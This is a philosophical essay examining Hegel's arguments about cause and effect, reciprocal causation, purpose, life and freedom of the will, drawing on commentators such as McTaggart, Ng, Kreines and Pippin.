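The remark relies on the claim that cause and effect share their content. If that claim fails for ladders, the difference between food and blood is no reason to deny that food is a cause. The weaker claim about explanation supports part of what Hegel says. Food supplies the material for blood but does not explain why the material becomes blood, and a cow and a mouse that eat the same grain build very different bodies from it. Still, a person who is short of iron and eats more of it will usually make more blood, and most people would call that an effect of the food. Food is an efficient cause of blood in the ordinary sense, and Hegel can deny this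 only by restricting "cause" to things that pass on their own content.

McTaggart finds two further problems. First, Hegel says that cause and effect does not apply to the mind, though he has just used a person's disposition and deed as an example of it. Second, the case of Caesar, whose ambition was itself mental, suggests that living and thinking things cannot enter into causal relations at all, even with one another. McTaggart asks how a concept with such a large exception can belong to a series of concepts meant to apply to all of reality. But a milder reading could avoid these problems, because Hegel immediately goes on to discuss what follows if we apply cause and effect to these cases "although improperly". On this reading, we can speak of causes here, but we learn little about a living thing by doing so.

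### Too few causes and too many

Just before this remark, Hegel describes a man whose father was shot dead in battle and who developed a talent in the circumstances that followed. Someone might name the shot, the war, or whatever caused the war as the cause of his skill. Hegel raises the case as an apparent exception to his claim that cause and effect share the same content, since a shot and a skill have none in common. He answers that the shot was only one factor, and that only all the factors together contain the complete effect. He then corrects himself and says that the shot was "not cause at all", merely one of the circumstances that made the talent possible.

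Karen Ng uses the example to make a broader argument in *From Actuality to Concept in Hegel's Logic*. She makes the talent musical and adds the steel in the gun, the fog on the day of the battle and the overzealous monarch who started the war to the list of possible causes. She argues that a mechanistic account gives too few causes, because the series has no end and the set of conditions is never complete, but also too many, because it has no criterion for telling essential causes from accidental ones. It cannot capture the fact that the man developed his talent himself, whatever was going on around him.

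Ng takes Hegel's remark to be specifically about mechanistic causality, and she inserts the word "mechanistic" when she quotes it. She has some reason to, because a few pages later, she reports, Hegel calls finite or external causality mechanism and claims that reciprocity overcomes it. Later in the book, he calls teleology, or explanation by ends, "the truth of mechanism", as Kreines (2004) points out in *Hegel's Critique of Pure Mechanism*. But in the passage about the bullet, Hegel is only defending the identity of cause and effect, so the passage gives Ng's argument less support than she takes from it, though her argument may still be good.

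The complaint about too few causes repeats the regress objection, but an explanation can be good without being complete. People can explain why a vase broke without tracing the clay to its origin. The complaint about too many causes is more serious, because a list of everything that preceded the man's talent would not show which items mattered.

Philosophers of science have a possible answer in interventionist accounts of causation, on which one thing is a cause of another if changing the first, while leaving other things as they were, would change the second. The fog was not a cause of the talent if the bullet would have hit the father on a clear day too. The gun's steel was not a cause either, since a gun made of some other metal would have killed him just as well. But the bullet was a cause if the son would have become a farmer had his father lived, and in that case Hegel was wrong to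 say that it was not.

Many other things also still count as causes, such as the son's surviving measles as a child. But interventionists can also compare causes. If the son had practised differently, he would have played differently, and both could have varied in many ways, whereas the bullet could only hit or miss. Practice would also have improved his playing in most other circumstances, while a generous uncle might have been enough to break the connection between the bullet and the talent. (Interventionists also ask how much detail the description of a cause should include, which matters for the question of whether mental causes compete with physical ones.) These comparisons recover much of the distinction between essential and accidental causes using only efficient causation.

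Hegel relies on a similar test himself when he says that a great event could have begun with some other trivial incident, since this is a claim about what would have happened without the actual incident. That claim is true of some events and false of others. For example, many stimuli can give a person a fever, but only the measles virus can cause measles.

Ng could reply that the interventionist sorts the causes of an effect but does not say which of several effects an activity was *for*. Practice made the young man skilful and also made his fingers sore. A change in how much he practised would have changed both, yet he practised for the sake of the skill. The interventionist can answer by considering changes in what the young man believed. If he had come to think that practice did not improve his playing, he would have given it up, but if he had found a way to keep his fingers from getting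 sore, he would have gone on practising. This separates the end from the side effect, but it relies on his beliefs and takes for granted that they are about playing and about fingers. Causal theorists who explain action by feedback and correction likewise take the content of a plan for granted. Ng's charge that efficient causes come without any mark of relevance therefore goes too far, but the interventionist has found that mark only in someone who already has beliefs and ends.

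### Wax, furnaces and stomachs

Hegel treated living things differently because they change what acts on them, but lifeless things do this too. McTaggart gives the example of a stylus, which makes an impression in wax but would have a different effect on a diamond or on water, so the result depends on the material as much as on the stylus. Hegel accepts this general point, and it leads him from finite causality to action and reaction. McTaggart adds that the point is hard to reconcile with the identity of cause and effect, because one stylus cannot be identical in content with several different results.

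A critic can add that living things differ from wax only in how much they contribute to the effect. A furnace turns coal into heat and ash, and a stomach does the same kind of thing to food through more complicated chemistry. If a chill gives one person a fever and leaves another unharmed, their bodies must differ in some way, and a physiologist will look for that difference among the causes inside them. On this view, Hegel has noticed that organisms have complex inner causes and has mistaken this for an exception to causality.

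The best Hegelian reply is that an organism maintains itself with what it transforms. A furnace's heat and ash do not rebuild it, and it gradually wears out. The body turns food into blood, and the blood nourishes the stomach that will digest the next meal. The organism thus makes its causes into the parts that do the transforming, much as Kant's tree keeps itself alive through its leaves. If this reply is right, an organism differs from a furnace in how its inner causes are organised, and making the furnace more complex would not remove the difference unless the furnace also came to maintain itself.

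Hegel does not argue for this in his pages on causality, where he says that these relations belong to the Idea, the final part of the *Logic*, which discusses life and cognition. Efficient causes also seem to make up every step of this kind of organisation, as when acid and enzymes break down food and bone marrow produces blood cells. The reply gives good reason to think that outside causes alone do not explain what a living thing does. But it does not show that inner and outer causes together could never make up a living thing, since the organisation Hegel needs is one in which causes act on one another in a circle.

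## Reciprocal causation and what it lacks

Every cause needs something to act on, just as a hammer can break only what is breakable. Hegel builds his account of causal circles on this point in the *Science of Logic*. He calls the thing acted on a "passive substance" and argues that it cannot be merely passive.

### How the line of causes bends round

Hegel's argument, under the heading "Action and Reaction", starts with the passive thing. When a hammer cracks a tile, the tile's brittleness is a joint cause of the crack. Hegel calls such a blow violence, meaning power that comes from outside, but he adds that the passive thing only "receives its due" from it, because the blow brings out what the tile already was.

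Hegel then argues that the thing acted on also acts back on the first cause. In the endless series of causes, a thrown stone also becomes a cause, but it acts on a third thing, the window. In action and reaction, the effect returns to the first cause, as when the tile stops the hammer. Both things are therefore active and passive. The line of causes, which would otherwise go on forever, "is bent round" into reciprocity.

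For colliding bodies, this agrees with Newton's third law. But Hegel's argument is logical rather than physical. A cause is a cause only through its effect, so whatever contributes to the effect also helps to make the cause what it is. As McTaggart reconstructs the point, the hammer could not have had the characteristic of helping to crack a tile without the tile, so the tile causes that characteristic in the hammer. This establishes very little, because by the same reasoning anyone who opens the *Iliad* today causes a change in Homer, who acquires a new reader. And some causes are not really affected by the things they act on. Starlight can reach a person's eye long after the star has burnt out, and nothing that happens in the eye can affect the star. Only observation can show which causes form circles, but Hegel's later argument about freedom would still matter if it applied only to those.

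### Kant's Third Analogy

Kant had already treated reciprocity as one of the basic concepts of experience. In *From Actuality to Concept in Hegel's Logic*, Karen Ng reads Hegel's chapter on substance, causality and reciprocity as an attempt to rewrite Kant's Analogies of Experience. These are three principles in the *Critique of Pure Reason* about how people can experience things as ordered in time: substance persists through all change, every event follows by a rule from something earlier, and things that exist at the same time interact.

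Kant's third principle addresses a problem about perception. Suppose a woman looks at the moon and then at the earth. Her perceptions come one after the other, as they would if she watched a ship drift downstream. But she could have looked at the earth first, whereas she could not have seen the ship downstream before she saw it upstream. She still cannot perceive time itself, so she cannot learn from it that the earth and the moon exist together. Kant concludes that she can know this only if each of them determines something in the other. If empty space kept them from affecting each other at all, she could not tell from her perceptions whether they existed together or in succession.

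Something other than mutual influence might settle the matter, such as a third body acting on both things. Even if Kant is right, his principle implies nothing about agency, because it covers any two things that exist at the same time, including two stones in a field. The earth and the moon alter each other's motion, but neither made the other, whereas Kant's tree produces the leaves that sustain it. Hegel needs to get from the first of these kinds of mutual dependence to the second, but Kant discussed them in different books and claimed much less for the second, which he treated as a guide for judgement.

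### The Spartans

Hegel thought that reciprocity was not enough to understand anything fully. In section 156 of *Part One of the Encyclopedia of Philosophical Sciences*, he describes historians who ask whether a nation's manners cause its constitution or its constitution causes its manners, and conclude that each causes the other. He allows that this is in a way correct about the Spartans, but he says it leaves us with a "mere dry fact", because we have understood neither the manners nor the constitution.

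The complaint is a good one, because Athenian manners and the Athenian constitution presumably supported each other too. Mutual support therefore does not explain why Sparta had its own manners and constitution rather than those of Athens. It explains at most why each lasted once both existed.

Hegel holds that people will be satisfied only when they see the two sides as factors of "a third and higher", the Concept, and that reciprocity stands merely on its threshold. For Sparta, this would mean tracing manners, constitution and every other side of Spartan life to a single principle that they all express. A historian might instead propose a common efficient cause. Spartan citizens lived among a much larger population of helots, a subject people who worked their land, and fear of revolt could explain both the military upbringing and the constitution. A Hegelian can answer that the Thessalians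 also ruled over a large class of serfs without living as the Spartans did, so the danger explains Spartan life only together with something about the Spartans. This is fair, but earlier causes may have produced that something as well. The dry fact does call for further explanation, but Hegel has not yet given a reason why that explanation must be of a different kind from efficient causation.

### Two blocks of metal

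A small calculation makes it easier to see what mutual causation adds. Two equal blocks of metal lie side by side, sealed off from their surroundings. Their temperatures in degrees are x and y, and a minute later they are x′ and y′:

x′ = 0.8x + 0.2y

y′ = 0.2x + 0.8y

If one block starts at 10 degrees and the other at 0, the temperatures change like this:

| Minute | x | y | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
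| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 6.8 | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 6.08 | 3.92 | 2.16 |

Each block affects the other. The first block was at 6.8 degrees at minute 2. It had kept 6.4 from its own 8 degrees and received 0.4 from the second block's 2. Those 2 degrees had come from the first block a minute earlier, so the first block, through the second, partly caused its own later temperature.

Yet each row of the table follows from the row above it, and no row depends on a later one. We can even calculate x without the second block. From minute 2 onwards, x is 1.6 times its previous value minus 0.6 times the value before that, so at minute 2 it is 1.6 × 8 − 0.6 × 10 = 6.8. The feedback is efficient causation in a loop. Both blocks approach 5 degrees, but they do not aim at it. If they had started at 14 and 0, they would have approached 7, and neither result would be a success or a failure.

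A Hegelian might object that dividing the process into minutes makes it look more sequential than it is. The 2 degrees the first block loses in the first minute are the same 2 degrees the second gains, so we are describing one exchange from two sides. This fits Hegel's claim, in section 155 of the *Encyclopedia*, that in reciprocity there is properly only one cause. The temperature difference between the blocks drives both changes, and each minute it shrinks to 0.6 of what it was, without outside influence. But nobody would call that difference an agent, so a single cause that determines its own next state is not enough for self-determination.

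Hegel would probably agree about the blocks. In his later chapter on mechanism, he describes the interaction of mechanical objects as "communication", in which a property spreads from one object to another without passing into its opposite. The hegel.net glossary entry *Interaction* quotes a student's transcript of his 1825 lectures, where he considers a ring-shaped perpetual-motion machine. Each member of the ring moves only because another moves it, and Hegel says the ring comes to a stop because it contains nothing "original". Joining the last cause to the first does not turn a series of things that only pass on motion into a source of motion.

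### The solar system

Hegel nevertheless saw some freedom in one lifeless system, the solar system. Koschel points out that Hegel repeatedly speaks of the "free motion" of the heavenly bodies, in the chapter on mechanism and in his philosophy of nature. To explain why a billiard ball rolls as it does, we have to find what struck it. To explain a planet's motion, Koschel says, we need to consider only its star and the other planets, and what first set it moving is not crucial. Koschel finds three aspects of freedom here: nothing outside the solar system determines the motion, an internal principle does determine it, and this principle is a law that belongs to a planet's nature.

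The claim is more modest than it sounds, because on Koschel's reading freedom comes in degrees and mere nature has no freedom in the full sense. Solar systems lack minds and proper self-determination. A planet cannot depart from the law of its motion, whereas a person can act wrongly. A planet also has no end that its circumstances might fail to match, so it never has to change its circumstances to suit one.

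Koschel expects the objection that outside causes must have formed the solar system. He replies that this changes the subject from why the planet moves as it does to where the system came from. That is a reasonable reply about origins, but the past also helps determine how a planet moves. Two similar planets can orbit similar stars, one in a circle and the other in a long ellipse, because they had different positions and speeds at some earlier time. The law fixes an orbit only when combined with such facts. Given them, it fixes every later position as long as nothing disturbs the system. This is exactly what Koschel means by predeterminism, so the solar system is still subject to prior causes even without outside ones.

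Even the solar system's independence from outside causes depends on where one draws the boundary. The star's pull is internal to the solar system but external to the planet. If we draw a boundary round the two sealed blocks of metal, nothing outside determines their exchange of heat either, though the exchange dies away while the planets keep orbiting. Koschel grants that a staunch opponent will see the same kind of causation in collisions and orbits, with different values for the variables. The example alone does not answer this opponent, and Koschel relies on Hegel's longer argument about mechanism to do so.

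### From necessity to freedom

In sections 157 to 159 of the *Encyclopedia*, Hegel steps over the threshold. With the two preceding sections, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. In reciprocity, each side is active and passive, cause and effect, just as the other is.
2. The distinction between two causes is therefore empty, and there is really one cause, which acts on itself through its two sides.
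3. So what either side undergoes comes from the whole to which it belongs, and nothing foreign compels it.
4. A whole that divides itself into distinct sides and remains itself in them is the Concept, and its activity is free.

Freedom in this sense is compatible with necessity. Hegel says that a good man knows that what he does is obligatory and is no less free for that. He also regards a criminal's punishment as the manifestation of the criminal's own act, although the criminal may see it as a restriction of his freedom. But both examples are about people who already have wills, so they illustrate the freedom Hegel wants to reach without helping him derive it from reciprocity. He calls this passage from necessity to freedom "the very hardest".

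The move from the first claim to the second looks like a mistake. Two boxers each hit and get hit, but playing the same role does not make them one. Hegel has a partial defence, since he says that the sides themselves cancel the distinction in acting, and that this is not just how we look at them. *Interaction* explains that he is describing a stage at which the relation has nothing underlying it that could also exist outside it. The entry turns this into a test of whether the sides would still be what they are outside the relation. The earth would still be a body with its own mass without the moon, and there could be hares without foxes. A thermostat's sensor and switch also survive separation, and it has just these parts because of the purpose of whoever connected them. But the root and leaf of an oak, considered as root and leaf, are nothing outside their relation, so the inference to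 a single whole has some force for them. However, the entry acknowledges that an oak is already more than a case of interaction, because it is alive.

The later claims face a different problem, which is that the freedom they establish would belong to the blocks of metal as much as to anyone. McTaggart takes "free" to mean unrestrained by anything external. A thing in complete reciprocity has no inner nature apart from what other things determine in it, so they can never force it to act against its nature. He accepts that this is freedom, but only of a negative and imperfect kind. His example of what it leaves out is a man in the Arctic who wants to see a palm tree. The same universe produces both his desire and the lack of palm trees, so the desire fits perfectly into the network of causes. But it is a desire *for* something that is missing. Only a being whose states have this sort of meaning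 can be restrained in the ordinary sense, and nothing in reciprocity explains how a state could have it.

McTaggart also asks how much a circle of reciprocal causes must include. Two things that act on each other still have other things outside them, and if the pair needs an outside cause, as a single thing does, the circle must widen until it contains the whole universe. McTaggart notes that Hegel assumes, without proving it, that any smaller group needs an outside cause. If Hegel is right, only the universe as a whole has nothing outside to determine it, so the woman who walks for her health is not self-determining. If he is wrong, smaller circles may be complete in themselves, though we would then need another reason to count her, but not the blocks, as free.

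### Whether reciprocity already has a purpose

Ng's reading would supply such a reason. She argues that reciprocity, as Hegel understands it, already has the form of internal purpose. She quotes his claim that what a substance undergoes in reciprocity is a "passivity posited by its own activity". Hunger might be an example, since it comes over an animal but results from the animal's own living. Ng connects this with Spinoza's definition of substance as the cause of itself and Kant's description of an organism as cause and effect of itself. In her view, Hegel thinks that self-causation makes no sense without some conception of a self, and that only living activity has the kind of purposiveness that belongs to a self. Living things are thus the first form of freedom, and self-conscious beings develop it further.

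Ng admits that the transition "can appear hasty". To support it, she turns to other works in which Hegel claims that self-consciousness arises when a living being contemplates life. A plant or an animal produces itself blindly, whereas a self-conscious being produces itself and understands what it is doing. On her account, someone who fully comprehends reciprocity has therefore already reached the standpoint of the self-conscious Concept.

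This makes good sense of Hegel's aims, but it may assume what it should prove. Being cause and effect of *each other* is not the same as being cause and effect of *oneself*. The first block of metal causes some of its own later warmth by way of the second, but nothing in the exchange has a purpose. If "reciprocity" covers cases like this, Hegel may have derived it from causality, but he cannot derive freedom from it. If it means the self-production of an organism, it does involve purpose, but the argument from action and reaction does not establish anything so demanding. Hegel himself postpones life to the last part of the *Logic*. The appeal to comprehension does not solve the problem either, since a physicist who understands the exchange of heat is a self-conscious subject and the blocks are not.

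Some readers would say that the charge mistakes Hegel's method. Hegel writes in section 159 that the Concept has developed out of the earlier categories and is also the ground to which they lead back. Radnik, in *Hegel on the Double Movement of Aufhebung*, uses Hegel's treatment of cause and effect to argue that the system does not advance in a single direction. This method is acceptable in principle, since a detective's theory can explain the clues that led her to it. But the detective also has to rule out other suspects, and Hegel has to rule out the obvious alternative, efficient causation in a loop, which accounts for the blocks and the planets without the Concept.

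Burbidge (2017) offers a more promising defence. He thinks that Hegel's concepts incorporate what thought has learned from experience and that thought keeps revising them through further dealings with the world. Hegel could then use what people know about organisms to support the step, but the step would no longer follow from reciprocity alone, and its success would depend on what organisms turn out to be.

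To justify this step, Hegel would have to show that some wholes have parts that depend on one another for what they are, and not just for their current state, as one block's temperature depends on the other's. The whole would also have to explain why it has these parts, without a designer or a common outside cause. *Interaction* says Hegel would still have to show that only a whole that divides itself into its own sides could explain this. And the whole's activity would have to be for something, so that it could go well or badly, unlike a planet's motion. An oak seems to meet all these conditions. But even that would not prove efficient causes insufficient, because someone could reply that an oak is an especially intricate loop of them. Hegel would also need an argument that no such loop, however intricate, could have these features.

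## From purpose to life to will: what Hegel adds to reciprocity

In the Doctrine of the Concept, the last book of the *Science of Logic*, Hegel tries to supply what reciprocity lacks. He works through four ways things can belong together, which he calls mechanism, chemism, teleology and life, before turning to thinking and willing.

### Mechanism and chemism

Hegel says that in a mechanical arrangement, the relation between things has nothing to do with their nature. Stones in a heap would be the same stones in a wall. He thinks minds can work mechanically too. Someone who recites a poem by rote has to be awake and want to recite it, but she gets from one line to the next only by habit, without using her understanding.

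Mechanical objects affect one another, so we can often explain why a stone lies where it does. But Hegel finds no "principle of self-determination" among them, any more than in the endless series of causes. He adds that a determinist can break off the series wherever he likes, because no object in it is a better stopping place than the next. The result of a mechanical process also has no special connection with its start, or as Hegel writes, the "end is not in its beginning". A landslide may leave stones in a row without aiming at one, whereas a bricklayer has the row in mind from the first brick.

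Hegel uses "chemism" for cases in which a thing's relation to particular other things is part of its nature. Part of what makes something an acid is that it reacts with bases. Hegel calls this readiness to combine "affinity", and he extends the idea to the relation between the sexes and even to love and friendship. He says that a chemical object "is not comprehensible from itself alone". Unlike stones in a heap, chemical things therefore depend on one another for what they are.

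But a chemical reaction uses up the difference that drives it. Hydrochloric acid and caustic soda produce salt and water, and then the reaction stops. To recover the ingredients, somebody has to start by passing an electric current through the brine. A self-determining process would have to renew its own conditions, and Hegel says that the chemical process does not "re-kindle itself".

Kreines, in a chapter on the *Logic* for *The Oxford Handbook of Hegel*, finds a further gap in explanation. If an acid is what reacts with bases, we can explain its behaviour only by referring to bases, then to whatever bases react with, and so on through a network of laws. Some philosophers suppose that something must underlie and support the network. Hegel thinks such a hidden support would explain nothing, and he accepts that things like acids are real but have no complete explanation.

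### The farmer and the plough

Hegel argues that an end differs from an ordinary cause because it maintains itself in what it brings about. Rain is gone once the roof is wet, whereas a farmer who sows to have grain intends at the beginning what he possesses at the harvest. Hegel says that in such activity "the end is the beginning" and the effect is the cause. The future need not act on the past, since the intention comes first, as with the woman's walk.

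A farmer puts a plough between himself and the soil and lets the iron wear out in his place. Hegel calls this indirect way of acting "the cunning of reason". The plough breaks up the soil purely mechanically, through pressure and friction, but it does so on this field in this season because the farmer wants a crop. Hegel ranks the plough above the enjoyments it provides, because they pass and the tool lasts. People have power over nature through their tools, although their needs keep them subject to it.

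Efficient causes can thus serve an end without working any differently. But the end belongs to the farmer, not the plough, which could equally be used as a weapon or displayed in a museum. Hegel counts the products of external purpose as means too. A house is a means, even if its builders may see it as an end, because it fulfils its purpose by sheltering people while the weather wears it away. As long as all purposes are external, we never find anything that acts for its own sake.

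Hegel adds a regress. The farmer needs a means to act on the soil, but the means is also an object, so he seems to need another means to take hold of it, and so on. In practice the series stops at his hands. Kreines (2020), in *Hegel*, reads this regress as Hegel's reason for thinking that external purposes depend on internal ones. People carry out their intentions with their bodies, and on this view bodies can serve this role because they already have purposes that no user gave them. If nothing had internal purposes, conscious purposes would merely accompany events. Hegel's contemporary F. H. Jacobi had warned of this consequence, arguing that if there are only efficient causes, people who believe they act out of love or anger are under an illusion.

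The regress shows that people must use some things without using other things to do so, but not that those things have purposes of their own. A man with an artificial hand that responds directly to nerve signals in his arm needs no tool to move it, yet the hand's purpose is as external as the plough's. A Hegelian can point out that the nerves are still alive. A causal theorist such as Davidson will ask why that matters if the man only needs his intention to produce the right movement. Hegel therefore needs a separate argument that some things have internal purposes.

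### What "the truth of mechanism" means

Hegel calls purpose "the truth of mechanism". Maraguat (2023), in *The Non-truth of Mechanism*, distinguishes this claim from a second one, that internal purpose is the truth of external purpose. Roughly, one way of explaining things has its "truth" in another if, on reflection, it depends on the other to explain what it is meant to explain. Neither claim means that mechanical explanations are false, since a plough cuts by the same mechanics whatever the farmer wants.

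Hegel blames Kant for avoiding this issue. Kant let people treat mechanism and purpose as two maxims and apply whichever suited the case, without asking which is true. Hegel thinks that finding examples of both in the world would not settle the matter either, because having two opposed principles does not make them equally valid. He does give mechanism credit as an attempt to explain nature from within, whereas the popular teleology of his day appealed to a mind outside the world and attributed trivial aims to that mind.

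According to Kreines, Hegel argues against a pure form of mechanism, which holds that a whole always behaves as it does because of its parts and their forces, never because of the kind of thing it is. But each part is also a whole with parts, so its kind cannot explain anything either. No way of dividing up the world would then explain events better than any other, and the mechanist could no longer distinguish explaining an event from redescribing it. Some things must therefore behave as they do because of what they are. The planets, for example, orbit as they do because gravitation belongs to the nature of matter.

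This is a good argument against anyone who denies that things have explanatory natures, but few mechanists do. Most of them think that electrons, for instance, have a nature that explains what they do. The argument also doesn't establish that things have purposes, since gravitation isn't for anything. Kreines accepts this and gives a different argument for purpose. We can explain why a tiger can catch deer by going from its claws and muscles to their chemistry, and from there to the network of laws. But we can also say that it has claws because they help it stay alive, and this explanation leads back to the tiger. So an organism provides a more complete explanation of what it does than an acid can.

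The fact that more complete explanations would be welcome is not evidence that any exist. On Kreines's reading, Hegel holds that people who inquire must presuppose that there is something more complete to find. Kant could have agreed and added that such a presupposition is what he meant by a maxim. So Hegel has to show that living things really have internal purposes.

Hegel's account of agency needs some things to have purposes of their own, but it does not need the universe to have one. Thompson, in *Contra Teleology*, argues against the usual view that Hegel's system is teleological, in the sense that final causes define the basic nature of the world. Kreines also thinks that for Hegel much of reality has no purpose at all. Even if Thompson is right, Hegel can still hold that some things have purposes of their own.

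### Why an elm has leaves

Hegel describes a living thing as an end that has its means in its own body, and says it consists of "members" rather than parts. A stone taken from a wall is still a stone, but a hand cut from a body soon follows the same chemistry as any other dead matter. Each member grows at the expense of the others and also serves them, and this activity produces the organism that carries it out.

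Living things also have needs. Hunger seems to be a simple case of the desire for something absent that McTaggart found missing from reciprocity. Unlike a chipped stone, a hungry animal lacks something and can feel the lack. This is why Hegel calls pain "the prerogative of living natures". He also thinks that outside things excite an animal rather than cause its behaviour, which is plausible insofar as the smell of meat draws a hungry dog but leaves a well-fed one asleep.

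Kant had denied that anyone could know such internal purposes to be real. Kreines finds two requirements in his argument. First, the parts of a thing must be there *because of* what they do for the whole. Benefit alone is not enough, since people in the Arctic benefit from the oil in seals, but a seal that escapes the hunters has not malfunctioned. Second, the whole must owe its form to its own parts and not to an outside designer. But an organism does not exist before it develops, so it cannot have caused its own parts to appear. A designer with the whole in mind could have caused them, but then the purpose would be external.

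Kreines finds Hegel's answer in reproduction, and he explains it with an elm leaf. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. A new leaf cannot have caused itself to grow.
2. It could grow only because earlier leaves fed this elm and its ancestors, which kept them alive to bear more leaves and more elms.
3. So a leaf of this kind is here because of what leaves of this kind do for elms.
4. Being a leaf of this kind is what it is to be this leaf. In Hegel's terms, the kind is the "substance" of the individual.
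5. So the leaf is here because of what it does for the whole, and no designer put it there.

The elm's kind plays the role that the designer's idea plays for a watch. Kant agreed that a gear is in the watch because of what it does there, even though that particular gear had done nothing before the watchmaker fitted it. The watchmaker had only a *kind* of gear in mind. Kreines argues that if this is enough to give the gear a purpose, Kant has no reason to require more for a leaf to have one. The account also explains how a leaf that has never absorbed light can be defective, since it fails to meet the standard set by its kind.

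The first elms, or the first living things, may have come about by chance. Kreines admits that this is harder for Hegel, but he replies that we agree a watch has a purpose without first asking where the watchmaker came from. That reply seems fair, but the fourth step is more doubtful. If a man runs a shop because his father ran it well, it would be odd to say that he is there because of his own good work. A critic can likewise say that the leaf is here because of what *other* leaves did. Kreines needs the kind to be more than a resemblance between leaves, and he supports this with the earlier argument that nobody can explain anything without kinds. But that argument showed at most that things have natures, not that a leaf's nature includes what earlier leaves did.

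The claim about kinds and individuals seems to fit a fire as well as an elm. Heat drives vapour out of the wood, the vapour burns and produces more heat, and sparks start new fires. A fire takes in material from outside and gives rise to others of its kind, and its heat is there because earlier heat of the same sort kept fires burning. Yet a fire that goes out in the rain has not failed at anything. A Hegelian will answer, as with the furnace, that a fire has no distinct organs that build and repair one another. But then it is the elm's organisation that sets it apart from the fire, and the claim about kinds and individuals does not explain the difference.

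### Whether natural selection makes internal purpose unnecessary

Hegel did not believe that species evolve, and Darwin published his theory 28 years after Hegel's death. Natural selection appears to explain the elm's leaves as it explains the teeth in Aristotle's example, without appeal to any purpose. Ancestors whose leaves caught more light left more offspring, and every step in that process is an efficient cause.

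Some philosophers conclude that natural selection explains what biological purposes are, rather than showing that there are none. Kreines discusses Karen Neander, who holds that a trait's function depends on its evolutionary history. The heart's function is to pump because earlier hearts spread by pumping, not by making a thumping noise. A malformed heart that cannot pump is still a heart, but it fails to perform its function. Neander stresses that selection acts on types of trait, not on single specimens. Kreines thinks she therefore relies on something close to Hegel's idea that the type makes the individual what it is.

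A biologist can group hearts by descent, as copies of copies of earlier hearts. Descent is a historical relation between particular organs, brought about by efficient causes. If it is enough to explain what a heart is for, the biologist doesn't also need to claim that the heart's kind is its substance.

Selection and internal purpose can still occur without each other. If elms had never varied in their leaves, there would have been no selection among leaves, but the leaves would have kept elms alive, and new leaves would have grown because of this. Kreines is therefore right that Hegel's argument does not depend on evolution. Selection can also favor something that does not serve the organism. Some mice carry a stretch of DNA that disables sperm cells that lack it, so a male carrier passes it on to most of his young. It has spread because of its effects, though it often harms the mice, and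 many that inherit two copies die or are sterile. Its history of selection is much like the heart's. To say that the heart belongs to the mouse's own purposes and this DNA does not, we have to mention how the parts of a mouse maintain one another, as Hegel does.

Natural selection thus explains how organisms with internal purposes could arise without a designer, which Hegel could not explain. Natural selection alone does not determine which effects serve the organism. That also depends on a pattern of mutual support among the organism's parts, but nothing here suggests that the pattern needs more than efficient causes. Kreines attributes to Hegel "a kind of compatibilism". On this view, the matter in an organism does what it would do anywhere, and purpose explains why this matter is present in this arrangement. On that reading, life shows that explanations by ends can be true of a world without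 any additional forces.

Being an organism is not enough for agency, because an organism's kind fixes its end. An elm, for example, cannot consider whether staying alive is worthwhile. Reproduction does not change this, because it only produces more organisms with the same end. Hegel calls the result "only repetition and the infinite progress". The next stage in the *Logic* is a being that knows and wills. For such a being, Hegel says, the true and the good are goals, so it can have a view of what it ought to pursue.

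### One decision

Hegel says more about willing in *Hegel's Philosophy of Right*, his book on law, morality and the state. Sections 5 to 7 describe three moments, or aspects, that every free act of will combines. Suppose the woman who walks for her health is offered a job abroad in the week her father falls ill. She wants the job, but she loves her father and dreads what her brother will say if she leaves.

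First, she can step back from each of these desires and ask whether to act on it. None of them settles the matter just by being hers. Hegel thinks people who mistake this ability for the whole of freedom end up with a "freedom of the void". If the woman refused to choose so as to keep both courses open, the offer would lapse and she would have stayed without deciding to. He thinks the same attitude led French revolutionaries to tear down one institution after another, because any institution is definite and so looks like a restriction.

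Second, she settles on something. To will at all, she must will something in particular, and she decides to stay with her father, which rules out taking the job. But tossing a coin would also have ruled out one of the two options, so settling on something cannot be the whole of freedom either.

Third, she remains herself in what she has decided. Staying limits her, but she does not experience the limit as something that happened to her. Even on a dull afternoon at her father's bedside, she can say what she is doing there and why. She works out for herself what the decision requires, perhaps a nurse at night, and she could reconsider if he recovered. Hegel's examples of this third moment are friendship and love, in which people willingly limit themselves for someone else and feel most themselves in doing so.

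The three moments have the structure that Hegel calls the Concept, a unity that gives itself a definite content and remains itself in that content. An elm has a version of this structure, since it keeps its form while it makes new leaves. But it lacks the first moment, because it cannot stand back from its own purpose.

The woman's case leaves open how she gets from the first moment to the second. If her strongest desire settles the matter, she may be only an onlooker, like Velleman's man whose resentment ended a friendship. If nothing settles it, her decision is like the random turn at the fork in the path. The case also leaves open what it takes to remain oneself in a decision. If her family had brought her up to believe that daughters exist to nurse their fathers, she might sit at the bedside just as calmly, but many people would doubt that she was free.

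Hegel thinks both questions have the same kind of answer. Choosing between desires that one happens to have is an incomplete freedom, because their content comes from nature and circumstance. A person is free when she acts on reasons she can endorse as a free being, and he thinks people find such reasons in the family, in working life and in the state. The woman stays because he is her father and needs her. Other people can understand that reason and argue with it, but they could not argue with a mere desire.

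### Pippin on owning a deed

Robert Pippin develops this idea in *Hegel's Practical Philosophy* (2008). On his reading, Hegel holds that a deed is mine if I can see it as an expression of myself, which I can do only if I did it for reasons I can acknowledge to others as my own. Hegel does not explain free action by a special kind of cause, whether a desire that works in the right way or a power to begin a new series of events. On this account, being an agent is more like being a citizen than like having a heart, because it is a standing that people have in a community whose members hold one another answerable for what they do.

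Pippin also denies that an intention is complete in the mind before the deed. The woman says she is staying out of love. But she seldom sits with her father and often reminds him of the job she gave up. Her brother tells her she has stayed in order to be owed something. If his description fits what she does better than hers, she cannot refute him by reporting how she felt when she decided. But he cannot describe her deed however he likes either. Hegel says in the *Philosophy of Right* that people are responsible only for the aspects of a deed they knew about, so that Oedipus, who did not know the man he killed was his father, cannot fairly be accused of parricide.

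Nobody can make a consideration a good reason merely by thinking it is one, because then having a reason would be no different from seeming to have one. On Pippin's view, that difference exists in a practice in which people ask one another for reasons and accept or reject the answers. To take part, a person must treat others as answerable and be treated as answerable by them. Hegel calls this mutual treatment recognition, and on this view nobody can be an agent in the full sense without it.

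The weak point in Pippin's argument is the move from a standard that does not depend on my opinion to one that depends on a community. A bridge stands or falls whatever its builder thinks, so she can discover that she built it badly even if nobody corrects her. The argument is more convincing about ends than about means, because she cannot learn from a collapse whether the bridge was worth building.

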